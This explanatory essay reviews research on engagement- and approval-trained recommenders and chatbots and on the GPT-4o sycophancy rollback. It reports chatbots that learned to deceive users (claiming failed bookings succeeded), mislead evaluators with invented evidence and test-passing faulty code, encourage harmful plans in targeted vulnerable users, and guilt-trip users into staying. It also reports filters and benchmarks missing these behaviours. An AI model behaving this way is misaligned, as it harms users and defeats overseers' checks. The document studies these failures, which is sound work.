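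In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how such influence might harm users. Their simulated users began with similar tastes and became more predictable if those tastes moved towards certain points. A recommender with a long horizon earned 7.49 units of engagement, against 5.71 for one that considered only the next step. But judged by the users' original tastes, the content they chose was worth −0.08 with the long-horizon recommender and 1.99 with the short-horizon one. The long-horizon recommender had drawn most users towards the same tastes, and the short-horizon one had done so less strongly.

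These experiments show that ordinary training methods can produce systems that find and use ways to influence users, where such ways exist. The experiments do not show how much real feeds influence users, because the researchers wrote the effects on users into the simulations. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose a setup in which the system would act on its incentive.

### What recommenders learn from now

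Recommender research in 2026 still relies on engagement signals, though some of the methods are new. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to imitate the users of a Chinese short-video platform. Some of the team work at ByteDance, which developed TikTok. The team started with the records of 2.5 million users, including likes, shares, favourites, dislikes and comments, and the model learned to predict how someone with a given history would respond to a new item.

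Li and colleagues then use this simulated user to train a recommender. The recommender proposes several items for the same history, and the simulated user's predicted responses become its reward. The experiments used public data on books, films and local businesses rather than a live feed, and the reward was a predicted rating from one to five. The researchers note that a company could adapt the method to other business goals by weighting signals differently.

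The recommender cannot earn reward by changing the simulated user, because the history stays fixed while the recommender compares items. However, the simulated user was trained on the behaviour of people whose habits the platform's earlier recommendations may already have shaped. If those recommendations had made people more responsive to outrage, the new recommender would earn more reward for items that provoke it, even though it had no incentive to make people more responsive.

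AI agents now do some of the engineering as well. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that read papers, propose changes to industrial recommender models and run the experiments. They judge the results by AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive outcomes above negative ones, on prediction tasks that the business defines. The new model beat the business's baseline in 560 of 636 completed experiments that changed a model. This process selects models for predictive performance, much like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' simulation. A model cannot improve its score on old records by changing the people in them, but selection could again reward influencing users if each model learns from behaviour that the previous one helped to shape.

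Researchers are also still working on optimizing engagement over longer periods. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) is about learning rewards for lasting engagement and cites earlier work on retaining users and predicting when they will return.

### Proposed cures

The simplest fix is to reward only the user's immediate response. This removes the incentive to show provocative articles in the worked example, but it doesn't discourage clickbait. It is also surprisingly hard to make a system ignore future rewards. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a player that cooperated lost half a point immediately and gained a full point in the next round. A player that optimized only its immediate score should never cooperate.

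Simple learning methods passed this test, but they often failed once the researchers added an outer loop of selection. Q-learning failed in three of five runs even without the loop, cooperating 80–90% of the time although it was set to ignore future reward. Because it tended to repeat its last move, its cooperative moves often came just after other cooperative moves, when rewards were higher anyway. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from the later effects of its own actions. This worked well in the game but not on the simulated news site.

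Everitt and colleagues suggest breaking the chain of arrows instead. Designers would train a separate model to predict what the original reader would have clicked, and would reward the feed for those predicted clicks rather than real ones. Changing the reader would then not increase the feed's reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change for reasons unrelated to the feed, so someone who became interested in politics would keep getting a feed built for their old interests.

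Developers can also keep rewarding real engagement but penalise the system when users drift from a baseline. In their 2022 simulations, Carroll and colleagues scored content by users' current tastes, their original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed, weighting the three scores equally. Under this objective, the long-horizon recommender's content scored 6.21 by users' original tastes, up from −0.08. Engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which was below even the short-horizon recommender's 5.71. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company whose revenue depends on engagement may not accept it.

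Ward and colleagues raise a different objection, that a penalty gives the system a reason to keep people as they are. A feed might hide gardening articles from someone about to take up gardening, because a new hobby would move that person away from the baseline.

Path-specific objectives are meant to avoid this by neither rewarding nor penalising changes in the user. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of a system's environment delicate if its desired state is hard to specify and deliberate interference can easily do harm, as with political beliefs. Training scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action, so only effects that reach the reward by other paths count.

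In the worked example, provocative articles would now score 0.5 at every step, because the score excludes the change in the reader. Calm articles would score higher over three steps, 1.8 to 1.5. The system could still respond if the reader developed a taste for provocative articles elsewhere, since each new decision can start from the reader's current state.

When Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, users' interests drifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Their interests still drifted because the simulated users come to like whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if its accidental influence is mostly harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability and consider hard to prove. The method also needs an estimate of what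 would have happened to the user under the default action. Experiments alone cannot provide this estimate beyond a single step, so designers must rely on simulations or further assumptions.

### Who decides what the user would have become?

Penalties and path-specific objectives usually need a baseline for how the user would have changed without the system, which nobody can observe. For Carroll and colleagues in 2022, the ideal baseline was how preferences would develop in a person who knew about all the available content and had full control over that development. They used a random feed as an approximation because it at least doesn't choose content strategically. But a random feed also influences people, and its effects are not obviously any more natural.

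Someone also has to decide which changes matter. Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but not their loyalty to the news site, reasoning that a site may fairly win loyalty through good service. That seems reasonable for news but much less so for an AI companion, where the user's attachment to the product may need the most protection.

Even a perfect forecast of how the user would have changed would not show which changes are good. The numbers in the worked example could equally well describe a reader who gets hooked on outrage or someone who finds opera dull at first and comes to love it. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, arguing that the influence can seem desirable if the story changes and the numbers stay the same. They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose and find a flaw in each.

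| What the system maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Approval at each moment, by the user's preferences at that moment | It pays to turn Bob into a believer |
| Approval of everything that happened, by the user's final preferences | The system can shape the person who gives the verdict |
| Approval by the user's initial preferences | Users can get locked into views they would have outgrown |
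| Approval by the preferences users would have had without the system | The system may not help people do better than that, and can still have reasons to influence them |
| Approval at each moment, with no departure from how preferences would have developed | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| Immediate approval only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less useful |
| Approval by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose the set |
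| An outcome that no version of the user would rank below having no system | Doing nothing is often the only option left |

Training a chatbot on people's ratings is closest to judging by final preferences, because people rate a reply after they have read it and been affected by it.

Carroll and colleagues proposed the last objective in the table. It allows beneficial influence, such as teaching, as long as every version of the person, before and after the influence, would accept it. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies, because Bob before the influence and the believer he might become want opposite things. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no useful action qualifies, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

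They are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which preferences should count when a person changes. But their analysis shows that avoiding unwanted influence is hard even for designers who care only about users' welfare, and most companies also have commercial reasons to want people to click.

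## What do language models learn when they are trained to win users' approval?

Most chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and companies can train on users' clicks at no extra cost. Because people click after reading the reply, a chatbot can earn a thumbs-up either by serving them well or by influencing how they judge the reply. The second is called feedback gaming. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chatbots trained on simulated ratings would learn feedback gaming.

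### Training on simulated ratings

Most of the experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. A second language model played the users and rated the chatbot in each conversation from 1 to 10, from the user's point of view. Williams and colleagues treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on both groups, had it hold a new batch of conversations, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. This is much the same as a company repeatedly retraining its chatbot on users' clicks.

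Nobody told the chatbot to manipulate anyone. It could find a better-rated approach only by chance, when one of its randomly varied replies scored well. It also couldn't memorise what worked on a particular person, because the researchers had generated about 128,000 opening situations across four settings and never used the same one twice.

In the first, the chatbot played a therapist. Users told it they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as gamble or take drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. One invented user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy more tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever, said she would be borrowing, not stealing, and advised her on how to keep anyone from noticing.

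In the second setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or an event. The booking software always returned an error. Users couldn't see the error, and they gave poor ratings if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. At other times it questioned whether the user should go, or acted as if it had never tried to book, for instance by asking for more details.

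In the third setting, simulated users were unsure about taking a risk, such as trying online gambling or neglecting their medication. They were more likely to go ahead if the chatbot encouraged them, and those who did had a good experience and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk. This setting is closest to the news feed that changes its readers, because the chatbot got higher ratings by changing what users did.

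In the fourth, users asked political questions that hinted at their own views. The chatbot already tended to agree with them, and it learned to agree more strongly, even with extreme opinions.

The chatbot learned behaviors that were not equally manipulative across the four settings. Echoing a user's politics is sycophancy, and inventing a booking is deception. Encouraging an addict's craving and hiding the risks from an undecided person fit the working definition of manipulation most clearly, because they exploit a weakness in the person's reasoning.

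Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues saw it again when they repeated the experiments with three sizes of Gemma-2, a family of models from Google, and early trials with a different training method gave similar results. The behaviour didn't require a long planning horizon, since the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the chatbot was not much more harmful than before.

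### Singling out a few users

Few real patients would approve of a therapist telling them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Some users were exploitable, meaning that harmful answers could win their approval, while the rest gave better ratings to sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

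Suppose, using invented numbers, that sound answers earn an average reward of 0.9 from ordinary users and 0.3 from exploitable ones, while harmful answers earn 0.1 from ordinary users and 0.9 from exploitable ones. A model that can tell the two groups apart then earns the most reward by giving sound answers to ordinary users and harmful answers to exploitable ones.

| What the chatbot does | Reward from ordinary users (98%) | Reward from exploitable users (2%) | Average reward |
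|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives sound answers | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.888 |
| Always gives harmful answers | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.116 |
| Gives harmful answers only to exploitable users | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.900 |

A chatbot that treats all users alike should give sound answers, because harmful ones would lose it far too much reward with ordinary users. But if it can tell exploitable users from ordinary ones, it earns the most reward by harming the exploitable users. This raises the average reward by only 0.012, which a company might not notice. But the reward within the exploitable group triples, and that difference can shape the chatbot's behavior during training if the conversation shows which group the user belongs to.

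A harmful answer can earn more on average even when the chatbot isn't certain that the user is exploitable. If p is the probability that the user is exploitable, a harmful answer earns 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) on average and a sound one earns 0.3p + 0.9(1 − p), so the harmful answer earns more once p is above about 57%. When only 2% of users are exploitable, a clue would have to be about 65 times as common among exploitable users as among the rest to raise p to that level.

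In the main experiment, the chatbot had strong clues about which users were exploitable. It received notes on each user, presented as its memory of earlier sessions, and the notes on exploitable users described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. In one of the follow-up experiments, which used other clues, exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned this pattern faster than it had learned to target gullible users. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the chatbot more careful at first.

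In another follow-up, both groups started with the same messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their replies. It gave harmful answers to 75% of exploitable users and 20% of the others. But half of the users in these follow-ups were exploitable, which makes a weak clue much more useful. The experiments show that a chatbot can target a very small group when the signs are plain and can pick up subtler signs when the group is large, but they don't show that it can find a very small group from subtle signs.

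### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. The data came from two public collections of human judgements about which answers are more helpful or less harmful. Even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, the therapy chatbot remained nearly as harmful as without it.

Filtering the training conversations worked better. Before each update, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

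In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that the filter had let through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from inventing bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of their plans, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this, even though its instructions explained that users could not see the errors and that hiding one was deceptive.

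This happens because the filter removes recognised tactics from the training data but does not change users' ratings, so the best-rated tactic it misses becomes the most rewarding one left.

Standard tests gave little warning either. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy, which check whether a model changes its answers or feedback to suit users' stated views, and one test of how often a model produces toxic text. The scores often barely moved, even after training in which every user was exploitable. When 2% were exploitable, the trained therapy chatbot's scores were indistinguishable from the original's. This is expected, because the tests did not include the kind of user who set off the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data improved the models' test scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer.

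### Do real people reward misleading answers?

All the ratings came from simulated users. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that repeatedly releasing such chatbots to collect real ratings would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers in this way. That is plausible, but the experiments can't show how many real users would do so, because the researchers chose what the simulated users would reward.

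Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a related effect on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers, and another to write computer programs. The question-answering model learned either from people's judgements of similar answers or from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the replies of two models. The programming model was rewarded for each program that passed its two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

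People then judged work the models had produced before and after this training, without knowing which was which. The team hired 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions, who had three minutes for each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes for each program. The team paid them more for correct judgements, which gave them a reason to look for mistakes.

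| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models got hardly any more answers right. The last two columns cover only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they show that wrong work had become more convincing. The evaluators used the full three minutes on answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

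The question-answering model learned to invent more believable evidence, including statistics, and to argue consistently for wrong answers where it had previously contradicted itself. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on running their own tests, all of which its faulty programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues used the same kind of training but rewarded actual correctness, the models got more answers right and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The flawed reward therefore seems to have caused the misleading behaviour.

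These evaluators wanted the right answer but ran out of time to find it. The experiment shows that training on a stand-in for human approval can produce replies that exploit the limits of the people judging them. It doesn't show that people would reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. Williams and colleagues think real users would be easier to game than paid evaluators because users reveal a lot about themselves during a conversation, while a model normally knows nothing about an evaluator and can only learn tactics that work on people in general.

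Meta has trained a chatbot on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can leave on Meta AI's replies (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). The researchers chose this signal partly because new users who left more hearts were more likely to keep using the product. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one. They then added this model's score to the chatbot's existing rewards for helpfulness and safety.

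In a live test, the number of hearts rose by 9.7% when the new reward had a small weight and by 28% when it had a larger one. The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. Its helpfulness score fell, especially with the larger weight, and its safety score fell with both weights. The prediction model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because users rarely like being refused. The team tried to filter such cases out of the training data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward to correct the bias.

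The chatbot also began signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, so saying goodbye was an easy way to get one.

This is a mild form of feedback gaming by a system trained on real users' reactions, and it does little damage to anyone's judgement. The other two rewards may have prevented something worse. Han and colleagues' chatbot also learned from a fixed prediction of users' reactions and was not repeatedly released and retrained. However, the live test measured how often people left hearts, and the team looked for changes in behaviour by comparing sample replies. Neither check was likely to reveal harmful behaviour aimed at a small group.

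### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A more serious case was OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes combined to cause the problem. The changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory also seemed to increase sycophancy in some cases, though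 OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

The incident is therefore weaker evidence about ratings than people often assume. OpenAI's account doesn't compare the update with a version that had all the other changes but not the new signal, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy the clicks caused. The incident does fit Han and colleagues' finding that a reward for approval competes with other rewards, and that the result depends on how much weight each has.

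The failure of OpenAI's checks is better documented. The company's standard tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The live comparison that led OpenAI to overrule its expert testers was also a poor check. The update had trained the model partly to win approval, so users' approval could not show whether the model had earned it honestly. OpenAI later called the decision to launch "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when live comparisons look good.

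### How people rate conversations that could harm them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, examined in *Who's in Charge?* whether users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, give high ratings to the conversations most likely to harm them. Neither OpenAI nor Meta has published figures on this. The researchers studied disempowerment, which they define as people forming false beliefs, making value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values.

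Researchers first used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in 0.076% of them. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. Beliefs were most often at risk because Claude validated what the user already thought, for example by agreeing that strangers were spying on them, and rarely because it made something up.

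Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether the risk concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. The share was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values, which they often said they regretted.

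Users seem to report harm in their ratings only when they have noticed it. Someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote can click thumbs-down, but someone whom Claude has convinced of a conspiracy has no reason to. A company that trained a model on these ratings would reward some of the conversations it should most want to prevent.

The data have limits, however. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Disempowerment also isn't the same as manipulation, because many users asked Claude to judge their partners or write their messages for them, and a chatbot that does what they ask isn't necessarily exploiting them.

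Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the kind of model that supplies the reward in training, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best from increasingly large groups of replies. As the groups grew, the chosen replies became neither much more nor much less disempowering. The preference model did not share the apparent bias of the thumbs-up clicks, but it did not correct the problem either.

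### How much sycophancy comes from training on approval?

Recent work suggests that much of language models' sycophancy appears before they are trained on human preferences, the stage researchers commonly blame for it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They tested whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and told people what they wanted to hear about personal problems.

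Before any preference training, the models fine-tuned on example answers already scored at least 92% as high for sycophancy as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples may matter more than users' taste for flattery.

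Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models at various training stages and found that different kinds of sycophancy have different origins. Even base models, which have had only pre-training, moved towards a wrong answer if the question included someone's claim that it was right. They moved further if the claim came from a professor than from someone unreliable. But base models mostly kept an answer they had already given when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every later version gave in more often than its base model, including versions that had been fine-tuned on examples but had not yet had preference training.

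These findings limit what can be attributed to training for approval, but they don't contradict Williams and colleagues, because the training differed. The open models learned from fixed collections of preferred and rejected answers, while the simulated therapist learned from repeated rounds of ratings by users, some of whom rewarded harmful behavior.

The effect of preference data also depends on who does the rating. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human preferences. Raters preferred the more agreeable of two replies over the less agreeable one by a margin of 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in the third. The margin was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

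There were exceptions. When users made a moral claim that the researchers' grading model judged invalid, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. Participants in Community Alignment, a collection of judgements from five countries designed to capture a range of values, favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. Chatbot Arena voters are ordinary users picking the reply they like, so of the three groups they are the most similar to people clicking thumbs-up in an app.

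Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that sycophancy can increase without further training. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A chatbot would also need profiles and memory to single out exploitable users.

Even a modest preference for agreement can have a large effect if training is strong enough. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised form of training that multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

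Suppose that a model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, and that agreeing always earns one more unit of reward than correcting the mistake. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β, so the model will agree about 40% of the time when β is 1 and 65% when β is 2. If the model had never agreed before this training, it still would not agree afterward. Approval training can therefore amplify sycophancy that a model learned in earlier stages.

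Rewards vary from reply to reply. Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for agreeing replies than for corrections, where r is a reply's reward and β is the strength of training. Strong training gives extra weight to the highest rewards, so a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high rewards can make agreement more common even if corrections receive higher rewards on average.

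They tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the language model's answer. On about 30–40% of these questions, the reward models scored agreeing replies higher on average than corrections. The team then generated several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more replies to choose from, the selected replies became more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest. This may help explain why preference training raised sycophancy in only some of Yang and colleagues' comparisons.

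Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but they have not tested it. The method would require a reliable way to detect such replies, and they warn that a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, much as the booking chatbot learned tactics that its filter missed.

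## How does designing for engagement lead to manipulation?

Engagement is the measured use of a product, such as messages sent, minutes spent or days on which a user returns, and it brings in subscriptions and advertising. A company that designs for engagement is measuring what it wants, whereas a company that trains a chatbot on thumbs-up clicks usually wants a helpful chatbot and is using a flawed measure of help. If a chatbot keeps people using it by making them feel guilty about leaving, the company's engagement figures are still correct, because more people did stay.

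Much of the selection also takes place outside training. Staff decide which version of a model wins a live test, which characters the app promotes and which notifications it keeps. They can make these decisions from a usage chart without reading any conversations. Manipulation gets into the product if some of these options happen to manipulate users and usage rises as a result.

### Chai's experiments with conversation length

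Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. An early paper from the company, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), describes how to build such a product for engagement. The researchers fine-tuned a small open language model on novels, then trained a second model on 50 million partial conversations from the app to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot generated four replies, and the app showed the one that the second model scored highest.

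In the version that worked best, a reply counted as engaging only if the user sent at least two more messages after it, so the last replies in any conversation counted against the chatbot. If a user says goodbye and leaves after the chatbot wishes them a good night, that reply counts against it, but a reply begging them to wait counts in its favour if they answer twice. Irvine and colleagues reasoned that people talk longer when they find a chatbot captivating. This is often true, but the rule doesn't distinguish a captivated user from one who is struggling to get away.

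The method made conversations up to 70% longer. A separate 30-day test compared three versions of the scoring model with a chatbot that had none.

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

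Predicting whether users would keep talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention, the share of users who come back. Predicting whether they would accept the reply lengthened conversations only slightly but raised retention about twice as much, and predicting both raised it most. People seem to return to a chatbot whose replies satisfy them, so a company interested in retention has a reason to care about more than the length of each chat.

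### Usage as the test of a new version

Live tests of this kind are now routine. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat model whose developers test every update on some of its users. The developers judge success mainly by how regularly people use the product and how much they use it when they do.

Software can also write the versions to be tested. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that rewrites the prompt for Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In each of eight cycles, the system proposed new prompts based on recent conversations. The developers tried these on users for about 48 hours and kept whichever prompt brought the most people back the next day. Seven of the cycles found a prompt that beat the existing one. Compounding the measured gains gives a 29.4% rise in next-day returns, but the winner of a noisy test usually owes some of its measured gain to chance, and the paper calls this figure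 inflated. The product's own usage statistics rose by 13.7% over the same period.

Coming back the next day may well be good for someone who needs support, and the published results contain no evidence that Ash's prompts became manipulative. But the procedure would have promoted a prompt that made users anxious about missing a day just as readily as one that helped them, if both had the same return rate.

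*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a chatbot tuned to a weighted mix of signals from users' behaviour, including whether they gained insight. Simulated users expressed more appreciation and agreement and seemed in a better mood, but they gained no more insight and were no less distressed. In a three-week live test with about 6,700 people in each group, the share of users who returned within a week rose by 2.6 percentage points, while active minutes stayed the same. The simulated users may not resemble the real ones, but the chatbot with higher retention seems to have improved mostly in how pleasant it was to talk to.

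The unchanged minutes also matter because companies often defend themselves by saying they don't optimise for time spent. A company could say this truthfully while selecting every update for its effect on return visits.

Some developers openly acknowledge that engagement is not the same as user welfare. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a way to predict which versions of a conversational AI product will do well in live tests, based partly on whether users return within six hours. It states that the target "is not user welfare" and that a person may return because the assistant was useful or because it wasn't. The researchers use the prediction only to choose which versions to test, and rely on randomised experiments and human review to decide what to launch. If those experiments also measure engagement, human review is the only safeguard against a version that does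 well by manipulating users.

OpenAI came to judge ChatGPT partly by how much people used it. According to a New York Times investigation that Khaleej Times republished in November 2025, the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure. The return rate counted in favour of that month's sycophantic update, which the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found too eager to keep conversations going.

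In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users complained that it was cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The memo shows that OpenAI treated users' less enthusiastic response to a safer model as a competitive emergency, but not that anyone there wanted a more manipulative chatbot.

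OpenAI says its aim is "healthy engagement". A spokesperson said the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

The moment a user says goodbye is a good place to look for manipulation, because the user has just stated what they want. De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish, a wellness app, and in 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The rate passed 50% in the longest conversations, so the most engaged users are the most likely to say they are leaving.

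The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. On each app, they had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations, exchanging four messages with a chatbot and then sending a farewell. Two researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and they agreed in nearly every case.

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
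| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The usually quoted average of 37.4% covers the five apps other than Flourish. Including Flourish would lower it to about 31%. The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they don't depend on a long relationship.

The audit can't show why the apps differ. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose from the popular characters on the screen, and Character.ai advertises millions of user-created characters. A clingy reply there might come from a clingy character that a user wrote. If the app displays that character because people spend a lot of time with it, selection for engagement still contributed to the reply, even though nobody at the company wrote the character or asked for a guilt trip.

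Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though its researchers had published a method for making conversations longer. The app may have changed in the two years between that work and the audit. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that rewarding long conversations always produces a chatbot that pleads with users to stay.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of humanlike chatbots, takes Flourish's zero rate of manipulation as evidence that such manipulation is a design choice. Flourish does show that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. But it's a public benefit corporation focused on mental health, and unlike the other apps, it sold no premium extras at the time. Because it differs from them in several ways, its result can't show which difference matters, or that the other companies knowingly chose their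 chatbots' behaviour.

To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie. They then sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies copied from the audit. They could leave at once by clicking a prominent button or stay for up to ten more minutes. They didn't know that they would earn a little extra for staying.

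In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional companion app, which ended with one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one. They rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table shows these results alongside each tactic's share of the manipulative replies in the audit. The audit also found a rare sixth tactic, ignoring the farewell, which the experiments did not include.

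| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
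| Complains that the user is leaving already | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than a neutral goodbye did. The hint, which arouses curiosity, had by far the largest effect. It raised the number of messages almost sixteenfold, although the paper's summary gives the increase as "up to 14×". The plea to stay, the kind of reply that gets into the news, had the smallest effect.

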